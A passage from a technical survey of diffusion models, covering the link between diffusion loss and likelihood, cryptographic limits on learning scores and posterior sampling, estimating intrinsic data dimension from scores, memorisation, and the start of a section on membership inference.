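Diffusion training uses all noise levels, which makes it almost equivalent to maximising the likelihood. By the likelihood identity, the diffusion loss averaged over the training samples equals minus the log-likelihood, apart from a constant and a remainder that shrinks like e⁻²ᵀ. The two methods agree exactly when estimating the mean of a Gaussian, because both return the average of the samples.

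Chewi and colleagues prove that the two estimators have the same accuracy in the limit of many samples. For both, the error multiplied by √n approaches a Gaussian whose covariance is the inverse of the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how strongly the log-density responds to small changes in the parameters. No unbiased estimator has a smaller covariance. The noising time must exceed ½ log n by a margin that grows with n to keep the remainder below 1/n. For a million samples, ½ log n is only 6.9.

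The theorem describes an idealised estimator that finds the best parameters within a correct family, and it requires the Fisher information matrix to be invertible. In large neural networks it generally isn't, because many sets of weights compute the same function. When errors are measured in predicted noise, the identity multiplies the squared errors by 1/(1 − e⁻²ᵗ), which puts most of the emphasis on low noise levels. Developers who weight all levels equally are therefore minimising something other than the negative log-likelihood.

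Under this result, white-box access has no advantage over the training samples, even in the ideal case. The result means that, at least in the limit, diffusion training preserves all the information those samples contain about the parameters.

### Where densities are hard to learn, scores are too

The steps above would turn an efficient method for learning accurate scores for a family of distributions into an efficient method for learning their densities. So if learning the densities is infeasible, learning accurate scores is too, provided L and the second moment are not enormous.

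Density estimates make it easy to test where data come from. To test whether an unknown distribution is Gaussian, we learn an evaluator from samples, draw fresh samples, and compare the evaluator's output at each one with the Gaussian density. If the distribution is Gaussian, the two agree almost everywhere. If its total variation distance from the Gaussian is at least 1/10, they differ noticeably on at least one sample in 80 on average. With 66 fresh samples, the test is right slightly more than half the time, and repeating it makes it reliable.

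An efficient evaluator for pancakes would therefore break the lattice assumptions. Pancakes are also mixtures of Gaussians, with one Gaussian for each layer, and the central layers hold nearly all the probability. For γ = 20, keeping only the middle 121 layers changes the distribution by less than two in a million in total variation. Chewi and colleagues conclude that if LWE is hard for polynomial-time algorithms, no such algorithm can learn accurate scores for general mixtures of d^c Gaussians in d dimensions, for any constant c > 0. Under the stronger assumption about LWE from the previous section, the same is true for mixtures of slightly more than log d Gaussians.

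"Accurate" here means an error of about 1/√(d log d), a factor of √d smaller than the error Song allows. Song's theorem is stronger for these mixtures because it rules out learning even much less accurate scores, and Chewi and colleagues acknowledge that it implies theirs. Their argument is more general because it applies to any family of distributions whose densities are hard to learn.

This bears on Song's question of which assumptions about data would exclude the hard cases and still fit realistic data. Any assumption that makes accurate scores efficiently learnable must also make densities efficiently learnable on most points. This requirement helps rule out candidate assumptions, but it does not provide one.

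*On Learning Parallel Pancakes with Mostly Uniform Weights* (2025) shows that pancakes can be hard to learn even when the layers have equal weights, rather than carefully chosen, very unequal ones. With k equally weighted layers, one can match roughly the first log k moments of a Gaussian. Statistical query algorithms then have complexity d^Ω(log k), which is more than polynomial when k grows with d.

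A better assumption is that the noise in the data is equally large in all directions. In 2025 Gatmiry, Kelner and Lee gave an algorithm that learns scores when each sample is a point from some set plus Gaussian noise of size σ in every direction. The set must fit into a moderate number of balls whose radius is not much larger than σ. Covering pancakes with a moderate number of balls requires a radius of about √d, because each layer extends in d − 1 directions, and the running time then becomes exponential. Data near a low-dimensional surface can be covered with much smaller balls.

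Chewi and colleagues also convert these scores into densities, in quasi-polynomial time. This is the closest result to a positive answer, but only in theory, because the exponent in the running time contains the seventh power of log(1/ε), which is about 44,000 for ε = 0.01. It remains open whether learning only a sampler for general Gaussian mixtures is as hard as learning their scores.

### Sampling under a condition

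With good scores, one can generate new points and compute the density of most of them. People who use diffusion models often also want to generate points that fit an observation. They might want plausible versions of the missing half of a photograph, or to reconstruct a scan from a few measurements. The observation is usually y = Ax + noise, where A is a known matrix that turns x into m measurements. The goal is to sample from the posterior, the distribution of x given y.

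*Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) proves that no efficient algorithm can sample from the posterior in general if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm can find an input that gives a specified output, except with negligible probability.

The obvious method is rejection sampling, which keeps only a generated x that fits y. If each of 100 independent measurements has a one-in-ten chance of fitting, this takes 10¹⁰⁰ attempts on average. Using the scores instead requires the posterior's score at every noise level of the reverse process. Without noise, that score is the model's score plus ∇ log p(y|x), which is easy to compute. With noise, the second term becomes ∇ log p(y|xₜ), which depends on all the clean points that could have produced xₜ. The denoiser returns the average of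 those points, which does not reveal how many of them fit y.

Gupta and colleagues first consider data of the form (s, f(s)), where s is a random string of plus and minus ones. Such data is easy to generate, but if y reveals only f(s), a posterior sample contains a matching s, so a fast posterior sampler would invert f. However, the scores for this example may be hard to compute. At intermediate noise levels, many strings could have produced the same noisy point, and possibly no efficient network can average over them. The example might then just be one that diffusion models cannot represent.

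They solve this by writing the two halves at different scales. Each bit of s shifts one coordinate far to the left or right. Each bit of f(s) decides whether another coordinate follows a fine comb of evenly spaced values or the same comb moved by half a step. These combs are like the one in the pancakes, but their directions are not secret. When the noise is small, a network can read s from the signs of the first coordinates, compute f(s), and select the right comb for each of the others. When the noise is large, both combs blur into the same Gaussian, so the network no longer needs f(s). These two noise ranges overlap, so a network of polynomial size can compute accurate scores at every noise level.

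To invert f at a given output, one encodes that output as combs, passes it to the posterior sampler as the measurement, and reads s from the signs in the result. Even a fairly inaccurate sampler would succeed at least a quarter of the time. If some one-way functions take exponential time to invert, posterior sampling also takes time exponential in m, and rejection sampling is close to the best possible general method.

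This assumption is weaker than the one behind the pancakes, because LWE itself would provide one-way functions. It is still unproved, and it would be false if P equalled NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve. In late November, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported on speculation about such breakthroughs. According to NPR, the fear that AI companies were withholding a result that would make modern cryptography useless proved unfounded.

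In this example, the investigator may have the whole model. The network computes f, so the investigator can generate any number of pairs (s, f(s)) and quickly check any proposed answer. The weights and the observation together determine which s are possible, but finding one is infeasible. The same can happen with a language model. If it writes a random s followed by f(s), all its next-token probabilities are easy to compute, but sampling an opening that fits a given ending would require inverting f.

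Posterior sampling can be hard even when the model contains no one-way function. *Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo* (2025) describes a result by Bruna and Han in which the data are independent fair coin flips. All the difficulty comes from a noisy linear measurement, which makes the posterior an Ising model, a physicist's model of interacting magnets that is hard to sample from in general.

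Still, Gupta and colleagues point out that people use approximate posterior samplers every day with decent results. The data in these applications are presumably easier than the worst case. Research on guarantees continues, for example in *Provable diffusion-based posterior sampling for linear inverse problems via DDIM* (2026), but if one-way functions exist, any efficient method needs some restriction on the data or the measurement.

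*Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics* (2025) suggests that a rough estimate of the answer may be enough. In a simple version of the hard example, an estimate within distance 1/3 of the true x already identifies s, which leaves only a Gaussian to sample from. Such an estimate is available when sharpening a slightly blurred photograph, but not when only f(s) is known.

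## Distributions that can be sampled without a usable score

A diffusion model that accurately samples Gaussian pancakes reveals their secret direction, because its scores point along it. But a sampler can be accurate without containing the information in an accurate score, as several constructed distributions show.

### Random strings paired with a hidden function

Kearns and colleagues built one such distribution from a pseudorandom function, a function f on strings of n bits that depends on a short secret key. f is quick to compute with the key, but no efficient algorithm without it can tell f from a function whose values are all random, even after seeing f's values on many inputs the algorithm chooses. Such functions exist if one-way functions do. Each sample is a random string x followed by f(x).

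Someone with a description of f can generate samples, compute f(x) for any x, and give the probability of any pair (x, y), which is 2⁻ⁿ if y = f(x) and zero otherwise. But no efficient learner can use samples alone to generate new correct pairs. If one could, we could train it on pairs from an unknown function, have it generate a pair (x, y) with a new x, and check y against the function's value at x. A random function's value would almost never match y, so a match would distinguish f from a random function and break f's security. Query access does not help, because the values of f at chosen inputs reveal nothing usable about its values at other inputs.

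Yet a trivial program that prints 2n random bits seems to do the job. Risteski and Vuong (2026) point out in *A computational phase transition for learning-to-sample from Ising models* that it would pass any efficient test. If R is a truly random function, the pairs (x, R(x)) are random bits unless some x repeats, and with n = 128 the probability of a repeat among a billion samples is about 10⁻²¹. A test that could tell the program's outputs from real samples would therefore also tell f from R. As with plain Gaussian noise in place of pancakes, only someone who knows the secret can tell that practically none of the outputs are right.

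### A correct sampler made from old samples

Even a correct sampler need not contain the relevant knowledge. Kearns and colleagues show this with a second example, which they call the hidden coin. The trivial program could not show it, because it samples the wrong distribution.

The maker multiplies two large secret primes to get N, and picks a number z that is not a square modulo N, meaning that no x² leaves the remainder z when divided by N. For each sample, the maker draws a random x and outputs the remainder of x² with probability r, and the remainder of z·x² otherwise. Anyone who knows the primes can easily tell squares from non-squares. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can do so without the primes if z is well chosen.

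A learner who sees only samples can store them and generate new ones by multiplying a randomly chosen stored number by a fresh random square. This works because a square times a square is a square, and z·x² times a square is z times a square. For example, suppose N = 7 × 11 = 77, z = 6, and the stored number is 24, which is 6 × 2². Multiplying it by 3² gives 216, which leaves remainder 62 when divided by 77. The learner has produced a new non-square of the form z·x² without knowing that it is a non-square.

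The new outputs follow the true distribution, except that the share of squares is the share in the stored sample. With ten thousand stored numbers, that share is within about 0.01 of r. The learner's program doesn't contain the primes, so someone who reads it still cannot tell whether a given output is a square, and cannot compute the output's probability unless r is one half. The maker's program samples practically the same distribution, and if it contains the primes, someone who reads it can tell which outputs are squares and compute their probabilities.

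Kearns and colleagues conjecture that no efficient learner can do much better here than storing its samples, and that its program must therefore grow as the required accuracy increases. White-box access to such a program would reveal much of its training set and little else about the distribution.

### Easy to sample, hard to denoise

The previous section showed how to compute densities from accurate scores. The reverse conversion can fail, even for a fully specified distribution. *Computational bottlenecks for denoising diffusions* (Montanari and Vu, 2026) gives an example that starts with a random vector u with n entries, of which k are ±1/√k and the rest are zero. A data point is the n × n matrix x = uuᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is uᵢuⱼ. It is easy to sample x and to compute its probability, because all the possible matrices are equally likely. For n = 350 and k = 20, there are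 about 10³⁸ of them.

A diffusion model also needs to denoise these matrices. Montanari and Vu let time run from noise to data. At time t the noisy matrix is

yₜ = t·x + √t·g,

where g is Gaussian noise, so the signal becomes clearer as t grows. The sampler starts from zero at t = 0. In each step of length Δ it adds Δ times the drift, which is the denoiser's best guess at x given y, and fresh noise of size √Δ. At a large t, dividing y by t gives the sample.

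If k is much larger than √n but much smaller than n, the ideal denoiser starts to recover x at about t = 2k log(n/k). The best known efficient methods look for an unusually large eigenvalue of the noisy matrix, which stands out only when t exceeds n/2. For n = 350 and k = 20, these formulas, which are meant for large n, give about 114 and 175. Montanari and Vu's results rest on the conjecture that before t = n/2 no polynomial-time denoiser does noticeably better than always guessing the zero matrix, at least when k is large enough. Related problems provide a lot of evidence for this, but as with the pancakes, there is no unconditional proof.

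Under the conjecture, an efficient network that minimises the training loss should return almost zero before n/2 and almost exactly x after it. Both outputs are right for the training data, because a noised training matrix contains x from the beginning. But during generation, the only source of signal is the network's own drift. Since the drift is close to zero up to n/2, y is still practically pure noise then. A network that correctly detects pure noise keeps returning zero, so the final sample is close to the zero matrix, which is nothing like the data.

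This does not contradict the theorem that accurate scores give accurate samples. The network's loss is nearly the lowest that any efficient network can reach, but the ideal denoiser's loss is much lower between the two thresholds. More training data would not help, because the obstacle remains even for someone who knows the distribution exactly.

Montanari and Vu prove that any reasonable efficient denoiser can be modified to fail in this way. Their modified denoiser returns zero before the threshold if the original's guess is not already tiny, and after the threshold if an efficient test finds no signal. On noised real data these changes almost never matter, and they alter the drift by an amount that shrinks faster than any power of 1/n. But the modified sampler's outputs are about as far from the target as they can be.

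That leaves open whether some other network with an equally good loss might sample correctly. A further theorem rules this out for a slightly different distribution, which yields the zero matrix half the time, if the network's output does not change too abruptly with its input after the threshold. Networks with a bounded number of layers and suitably bounded weights meet this condition. A network whose output changes more abruptly might sample correctly, but minimising the loss would be a poor way to find it, because networks that fail would have practically the same loss.

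In an experiment with n = 350 and k = 20, Montanari and Vu trained a graph neural network on this modified distribution. The network denoised better than two versions of the eigenvalue method, but it also failed to get past the barrier at n/2 and sampled poorly.

A diffusion sampler can produce perfect samples even if its training loss is high. Montanari and Vu construct a drift that uses the first random noise vector to draw a matrix x′ directly from the distribution, then returns x′ at every step, so the sampler ends at x′. This drift is useless as a denoiser, with an average squared error of 2, compared with 1 for always guessing zero. An investigator who evaluates its supposed scores learns only x′, a single sample.

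Requiring the sampler's whole path from noise to data to have nearly the right distribution rules out such tricks. One can start a sampler that meets this requirement from any noisy matrix y, run it to the end many times, and average the results. Montanari and Vu prove that this average approximates the ideal denoiser, which gives the score. So if the conjecture holds, no efficient diffusion sampler can follow the right path here.

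A developer who knows how the data arose can avoid the difficulty by running the diffusion on the vector u, which has an efficiently computable denoiser, and computing uuᵀ at the end. This model samples x correctly and has an accurate score for u, but its weights still provide no efficient way to compute the score of x at the difficult noise levels.

### Known parameters, but no way to sample

Risteski and Vuong study a case in which a learner has both samples and a complete formula for the distribution, and still cannot generate anything new. Their distributions are Ising models, which assign N spins the values +1 or −1 with a probability proportional to

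exp(½ xᵀJx + hᵀx).

The matrix J specifies how strongly each pair of spins interacts, and the vector h biases individual spins up or down. Anyone with J and h can quickly compute how much more likely one configuration is than another.

The construction uses digital signatures. The signer uses a private key to sign messages and publishes a second key that anyone can use to check a signature. The scheme is secure if nobody without the private key can produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing signatures on many messages of their choice.

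Risteski and Vuong write the checking procedure as a circuit of NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. Each input bit and each gate gets a spin. The interactions then have to make wrong gate values improbable. For a gate with input bits a and b and output bit c, one expression that works is

ab − 2(a + b)(1 − c) + 3(1 − c).

It is zero when c is correct and at least 1 when c is wrong, and it contains only products of two bits, as an Ising model requires. If we subtract a large multiple of it in the exponent for every gate, correct computations remain equally likely and all others become extremely rare. We then use h to fix the bits of the public key and set the circuit's output to "valid". A typical sample is then a message with a valid signature, along with the intermediate steps of checking it.

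If an efficient algorithm could learn to sample from this model, a forger could compute J and h from the public key, get signatures on some random messages, and give the algorithm all of this as parameters and training samples. Any fresh sample it produced would contain a valid signature on a new message, which is a forgery. So, except with tiny probability, an efficient learner's output either repeats a message from its training data or contains an invalid signature. Risteski and Vuong call the first memorisation, even if the old message has a different valid signature, and the second hallucination.

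These failures are easy to catch, unlike those of the trivial program for pseudorandom functions. Anyone with the public key and the training data can check whether the message is new and the signature is valid.

The result needs a signature scheme in which each message has the same number of valid signatures, so that signing random messages gives the right distribution. Risteski and Vuong use a scheme by Waters, whose security rests on the computational Diffie–Hellman assumption that, in certain groups, it is infeasible to find gᵃᵇ from g, gᵃ and gᵇ. A large quantum computer could find gᵃᵇ, but the technique also works with other signature schemes.

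Ising models can behave like this even when the total interaction on each spin is bounded. Risteski and Vuong show this by replacing each spin with a large group of spins whose majority stands in for the original. Efficient algorithms can learn to sample when the difference between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of J is below 1, but there are hard models whose difference is above 1 by an arbitrarily small amount. Known methods can efficiently estimate the parameters of these models from samples, even though learning to sample from them is hard.

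The signer can easily sample the original model by signing random messages and filling in the gate values. An investigator who read the private key from the signer's program could sign any chosen message. This is computationally infeasible from the samples or from J and h, even though J and h give an exact formula for the distribution.

### Sampling without learning the parameters

Conversely, *Efficiently learning and sampling multimodal distributions with data-based initialization* (Koehler, Lee and Vuong, 2024) describes Ising models that one can learn to sample using a moderate number of examples, although finding their parameters would take exponentially many.

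In their example, every pair of n spins favours agreement with equal strength, except that one unknown pair may not interact. With n = 50 and interactions of strength 1, flipping one spin when all the spins agree makes the configuration about e⁹⁸ times less likely, so practically every sample is all plus or all minus. A missing interaction changes only the probabilities of configurations too rare to appear in practice.

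A sampler learned from a feasible number of examples therefore cannot reveal which interaction is missing, however much computation the investigator has. But a programmer who knew the true parameters could have written them into a sampler whose outputs would look the same, and anyone reading its code could find the parameters.

The general method estimates how each spin depends on the others. It then starts from a randomly chosen stored training sample and repeatedly picks a spin and redraws it using that estimate. This process can take exponentially long to get from mostly plus spins to mostly minus. Starting from training samples avoids the problem because they already include both kinds of configuration in the right proportions.

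Koehler and colleagues prove a similar result for continuous data, where the sampler follows the un-noised score and adds noise. In the previous section's example of two Gaussians at −10 and +10, that score contained almost no information about the share w of the data at +10. A sampler that starts from stored data still gets w right. For a mixture of m well-behaved components, it needs about m/ε² stored samples, up to a logarithmic factor, to reach a total variation error of ε. An investigator would have to look for w in the stored samples rather than in the score.

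### When the sampling circuit helps

Research on white-box learning examines what can be extracted from a sampler in general. The learner is given the circuit that produces its labelled examples and must find an efficient rule that predicts labels nearly as accurately as the best possible rule, even if that best rule takes too long to compute.

*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* explains that this is possible for all efficient sampling circuits exactly when auxiliary-input one-way functions do not exist. An auxiliary-input one-way function is a family of easily computed functions, one for each public string z, and every efficient method of inverting them fails for some z. Assuming these exist is weaker than assuming ordinary one-way functions exist, because the hard strings z may be difficult to find.

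Inversion is enough to predict the label of a given x. We run the inverter on the part of the circuit that produces x to get random bits r that could have led to it, then feed r into the part that produces the label. This gives a plausible label. If the inverter picks uniformly among all the r that fit, repeating this and taking the majority label gives nearly the best possible prediction.

Conversely, if such one-way functions exist, so do generators that stretch a short random seed into a longer string that looks random. A circuit can output the beginning of such a string as the example and the next bit as the label. The circuit is easy to run. With unlimited time, one could predict the label better than chance, but an efficient learner that did so would break the generator.

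It is still open whether white-box learning becomes easier when the learner only has to match the best predictor of some fixed size. But if any of the cryptography in this section is secure, no efficient method can extract good predictions from every sampling circuit.

Xiao's *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate* proves that, when learning from samples alone, if it is hard to learn to predict labels, it is also hard to learn to generate data. The survey's proof uses white-box learning. An algorithm that could learn a generator for every efficiently sampled distribution would also rule out these one-way functions. One could then learn a generator of labelled examples and extract a predictor from its circuit.

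White-box access may help a great deal or not at all, depending on the circuit. A circuit that draws x and then computes f(x) contains a way to label any x. Two circuits based on RSA encryption show the difference. The first draws a random number r below N and outputs x = rᵉ mod N and whether r is odd. The second draws x at random, recovers r = xᵈ mod N with the private exponent d, and outputs x and whether r is odd. With N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, the first circuit might draw 5 and output 26 and "odd". The second might draw 26, recover 5, and produce the same output.

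Both circuits have exactly the same output distribution. Someone who reads the second can label any x, but a reader of the first cannot do noticeably better than guessing if N is large and RSA is secure, because predicting whether r is odd is as hard as decrypting x. An investigator therefore cannot tell from samples alone, however many there are, which circuit produced them or whether the code would be worth asking for.

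## Reading the dimension of image data from a diffusion model

Theorists designed the pancakes, the hidden coin and the other examples so far to be difficult. But the scores of ordinary diffusion models trained on images also expose structure in the data, in particular how many dimensions the data really have.

An image of 28 × 28 grey pixels is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, and almost every point in that space looks like static. We can slant a handwritten 7, thicken its stroke or lengthen its bar and still have a 7, but most other changes to the pixels produce something nobody would write. According to the manifold hypothesis, data like these lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. The local intrinsic dimension k of an image is the dimension of this surface at that image, which is the number of independent ways the image can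 vary and stay plausible.

### Why the score points at the surface

*Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) uses diffusion models that add noise of size σ without shrinking the image. The score at a noisy point x is (m(x) − x)/σ², where m(x) is again the average of the clean points that could have led to x. When σ is small, only clean points very close to x contribute much to this average, so m(x) is practically the nearest point on the surface, and the score points straight at the surface. Stanczuk and colleagues prove this in the limit of vanishing noise, for data with a smooth density that is nowhere zero on the surface.

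If the density of the data varies along the surface, the score also has a component along the surface, but this component stays moderate while the pull towards the surface grows. Suppose the data follow a standard Gaussian along a horizontal line in the plane. With σ = 0.01, the score at a point one unit right of the centre and 0.01 above the line is about (−1, −100), which is less than one degree from vertical.

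### Counting directions

Near a data point, the scores thus cover the directions that lead off the surface, so we can find the dimension by counting those directions. Stanczuk and colleagues take a data point with d coordinates, make 4d copies of it, each with a little noise added, and evaluate the score at each copy. They make the resulting vectors the columns of a matrix and compute its singular values, which measure how far the vectors extend along each of d perpendicular directions. Directions off the surface have large singular values and directions along it have small ones. When the values are sorted from largest to smallest, the number of values before the steep drop is the number of directions off the surface, and subtracting it from d gives k.

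Suppose the data are spread evenly over a circle of radius 1 that lies flat in three-dimensional space, and the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.01. At the data point (1, 0, 0), the first and third coordinates point off the circle and the second points along it. If the noise moves this point to (1.012, −0.008, 0.005), the vector back to the data point, divided by σ², is (−120, 80, −50), but the score is about (−121, 1, −50). The second coordinate of the score is near zero because many points on the circle could have produced the noisy point, so the denoiser can't recover how far the noise moved it along the circle. With twelve noisy points, the singular values of the matrix of scores are typically around 350, 350 and 3.5. They drop sharply after the second, so the estimated dimension is 3 − 2 = 1.

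### Tests on surfaces of known dimension

Stanczuk and colleagues trained diffusion models on several artificial data sets and compared their method with three that use only the data points. The nearest-neighbour method estimates the dimension from the distances between a point and its closest neighbours. Local PCA fits small flat pieces to the data, and probabilistic PCA fits a single flat piece to all of it.

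| Data | True dimension | From scores | Nearest neighbours | Local PCA | Probabilistic PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 10 | 11 | 9.5–9.6 | 11 | 11 |
| Sphere | 50 | 51 | 34–36 | 51 | 51 |
| Winding curve | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 32 | 98 |
| Images of squares | 100 | 100 | 34–38 | 78 | 99 |
| Images of blobs | 100 | 98 | 35–40 | 18 | 985 |
| MNIST digits | unknown | 152 | 13–14 | 38 | 706 |

The spheres and the curve sit in 100 dimensions. The curve, (sin t, sin 2t, …, sin 100t), extends into all of them, so probabilistic PCA estimates its dimension as 98 instead of 1. The curve shows an advantage for the scores only over linear methods, since the nearest-neighbour method also gets its dimension right. But the nearest-neighbour method is much less accurate than the scores when the true dimension is 50 or 100.

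The artificial images have 1,024 pixels each. The squares have fixed positions and vary only in brightness, so their images lie in a flat space, which suits probabilistic PCA. The blobs vary in width, so their images lie on a curved surface, and only the diffusion model's scores give a good estimate when the true dimension is 100.

For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, nobody knows the true dimension. The estimates range from 66 for the digit 1 to 152 for the digit 9. Stanczuk and colleagues support the higher figure with autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a small set of numbers and then reconstruct it. Using more than about 152 numbers hardly improves the reconstruction. But each estimate is the maximum over many images of a digit, and a considerable number of images gave lower values. Stanczuk and colleagues argue that errors are much more likely to lower an estimate than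 to raise it.

They distinguish two sources of error. One is approximation error, which arises because the network's scores are imperfect. In a test on a 25-dimensional sphere, they added random errors to the scores, and the drop stayed in the right place as long as the errors were less than half the length of the scores. The method therefore tolerates far more error than Song's test for pancakes or the conversion of scores into densities.

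Geometric error arises when σ is too large. Uneven density then contributes more to the score, and a curved surface has different perpendicular directions at different noisy points. On the circle with σ = 0.3, the third singular value would be roughly a third as large as the other two, so the drop would be much harder to see. When Stanczuk and colleagues concentrated the data heavily on one part of a 10-dimensional sphere, their estimate fell to 7, while the nearest-neighbour method gave about 4.

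In *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) derive the effect of curvature by splitting the score into a pull towards the nearest point on the surface and a remainder. On a flat surface, the remainder depends only on where that nearest point is. On a curved one, it also depends on how far x is from the surface. For a noisy point x in the plane of our circle, at distance r from the centre, the weight of a clean point at distance s from the nearest one is proportional to exp(−rs²/2σ²). m(x) therefore averages over a wider stretch of the circle when x is inside it than when x is outside. At the centre, all clean points are equally near and have equal weight. The more tightly a surface curves, the smaller the noise must be for the simple picture to hold.

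### Estimators for large image models

The original method becomes impractical for large models. Stable Diffusion works on compressed images with 16,384 coordinates, so a single estimate takes 65,536 score evaluations. In *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) estimate that these evaluations would take two and a half hours per image, not counting the time to compute singular values. Their estimator, FLIPD, takes 0.2 seconds per image.

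FLIPD uses the fact that at a point on the surface, the density of the noised data is roughly proportional to σ^(k−d). On our circle, doubling the noise cuts the density to a quarter. An equation for how noise spreads turns this rate of change into a formula,

k ≈ d + σ²(∇·s + |s|²),

where s is the score at the data point and ∇·s adds up how fast each component of s changes along its own coordinate. Each direction off the surface contributes about −1/σ² to ∇·s and each direction along it almost nothing, so the circle gives 3 − 2 = 1 again.

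On a mixture of 10-, 30- and 90-dimensional data in 100 dimensions, FLIPD was off by 1.3 on average. The original method was off by 62 because it returned nearly the full 100, although it had coped well with a union of two spheres in Stanczuk and colleagues' own test. (*A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (2026) adapts the original method to such mixtures by making a histogram of the estimates at all data points and counting its peaks.)

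For real images, FLIPD's values depend strongly on the network's architecture, so they are more useful for ranking images than for measuring their absolute dimension. The rankings are sensible, though. On four image collections, their correlation with the size of the compressed PNG file was 0.82 to 0.88, compared with −0.01 to 0.44 for two methods that use only data points.

*A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Yeats, Jacobson and colleagues, 2025) estimates k, the dimension of the data surface near a point, from the training loss alone. A good denoiser removes the noise that leads off the surface but cannot predict the noise along it. Each direction along the surface therefore adds 1 to the average squared error, measured in units of the noise variance σ². For a perfect denoiser and small σ, the loss at a data point equals k.

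Their analysis also covers data scattered around the surface with a thickness τ. The loss is then at least

k + (d − k) τ²/(σ² + τ²).

Suppose the data have dimension k = 100 in a space of dimension d = 784. When the noise is ten times the thickness, the estimate exceeds k by about 7. When the noise is a tenth of the thickness, it exceeds k by 677, so the data seem to fill nearly the whole space. Any such estimate therefore refers to a particular noise level. Yeats and colleagues applied their method to cat pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5. The pictures appeared to fill most of the 16,384 dimensions at low noise and to have dimension zero at high noise.

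Small errors in the scores can also add up. FLIPD sums over all directions, most of which lead off the surface, as Osada (2026) notes in *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation*. If the network's score is 10% too weak in each of 3,000 such directions, the estimate is off by 300. Osada instead computes the eigenvalues of the matrix of the score's derivatives, with the sign reversed, and counts those below a cutoff such as 0.1/σ². The eigenvalues are near 0 along the surface and near 1/σ² off it, so a 10% error doesn't change the count. On nine artificial data sets with up to 3,072 dimensions, this method's average error was 6.6, compared with 307 for FLIPD and 313 for the better of two data-only methods.

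### New information or a better estimate?

The dimension is a property of the data distribution, and the researchers in these experiments trained their networks on samples. Samples alone are therefore enough to determine the dimension in principle, and as far as anyone knows, doing so is computationally feasible too.

Yeats and colleagues compared methods on the same 2,000 points from each of five surfaces. At its best noise level, their loss-based estimate was off by an average of 3.2 with a transformer and 7.5 with a simpler network. The best data-only method was off by 7.1, so the loss-based estimate beat it only with the transformer. The gap was larger on higher-dimensional spheres. For a 512-dimensional sphere in 1,024 dimensions, the same data-only method was off by about 90, while the error of the transformer-based estimate stayed small.

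Seo, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Minimax Rate for Diffusion-Guided Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation based on Fokker-Planck Equation*, prove a limit on how accurately any method can use n samples to estimate the quantity that FLIPD computes at a fixed σ. This quantity differs from the dimension k by an amount of order σ². No method, including those that first train a score network, can guarantee an average squared error below a constant times 1/(nσᵏ), where nσᵏ is roughly the number of data points within σ of the point x. A simple formula achieves this rate without a network by averaging the squared distances from x to the data points, giving each the weight exp(−distance²/2σ²), and dividing by σ².

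But the formula needs data points nearby. With k = 10 and σ = 0.1, it takes about 10¹⁰ samples to expect one within σ, ignoring constants. Seo and colleagues' lower bound holds only for datasets at least that large, so it doesn't rule out networks doing better on realistic amounts of data if their architecture suits the surface.

Theory only partly explains this success. Boffi, Jacot and colleagues (2024), in *Shallow diffusion networks provably learn hidden low-dimensional structure*, show that for data in a flat subspace, the number of samples a simple network needs grows exponentially only with the dimension of the subspace, even if that dimension isn't known in advance. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for curved surfaces. But for a 100-dimensional surface and a density with one degree of smoothness, their guarantee requires about 2⁵¹ times as much data to halve the error in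 the learned distribution. The estimate of 98 for the blobs clearly needed far less data than that, perhaps because the dimension is easier to learn than the distribution. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Li and colleagues that finding the surface takes a much less accurate score than learning how the data are distributed on it.

Samples already contain information about the dimension of the data, so access to a trained model therefore improves the estimate and avoids the need to train a model. All of these methods can work from the denoiser's outputs alone, because differences between nearby scores can replace the derivatives.

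### Losing dimensions to memorization

Seo and colleagues' formula is also what FLIPD would return for a network that minimised its training loss perfectly. If σ is much smaller than the distance between training images, the formula gives practically zero at each of them, because the image itself has practically all the weight. Such a network has learned a set of isolated points, which has dimension zero. On our circle, its score would be the arrow back to the training point, (−120, 80, −50), with no direction missing.

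*Losing dimensions* (Achilli, Ventura and colleagues, 2024) measured how real networks approach memorization. It estimated the dimension at a fixed, very low noise level in diffusion models trained on subsets of five image collections, including handwritten digits, faces and churches. The estimate was stable with around ten thousand training images or more, declined smoothly between ten thousand and one thousand, and approached zero for smaller sets. Memorization therefore set in gradually, as the networks lost one group of directions after another.

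To see which directions disappear first, Achilli and colleagues trained a network on 500 points from a flat 7-dimensional surface in 30 dimensions. The data varied widely in two of the seven directions and less in the other five. As the noise decreased, the estimated dimension rose from 2 to 7, as expected when finer variation becomes visible. It then fell to 5 because the network had memorized the data points' positions along the two wide directions. The points are further apart along these directions, so they become distinguishable there at noise levels that still blur them together along the narrow ones.

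Samples of the original data would not reveal this loss of dimensions, because it is a property of the model. The model's outputs can reveal it, at least once memorization is complete. For example, if a model can only reproduce 1,000 training images and picks among them evenly, 40 outputs are more likely than not to include a repeat.

The dimension can also be low at a single image even when the model generalises well elsewhere. Osada notes that earlier work found unusually low dimensions at exact copies of training images, and uses the new estimator to detect such copies in large diffusion models. A low value does not prove copying, because simple images also have low dimensions. The digit 1, for example, has a lower dimension than the digit 9.

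## Finding training examples: from samples, from losses, from gradients

An ideal generative model's samples would not reveal its training examples, but real models fit those examples better than other data of the same kind, and investigators can look for the difference. In *White-box Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2023) imagine an artist who suspects that a public image model was trained on their work and downloads the model to check. This check is called membership inference, and it can also do harm. If all the training records come from patients with a particular disease, membership reveals a diagnosis, as Tang, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks on Diffusion Models via Quantile Regression*.

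### Measuring an attack

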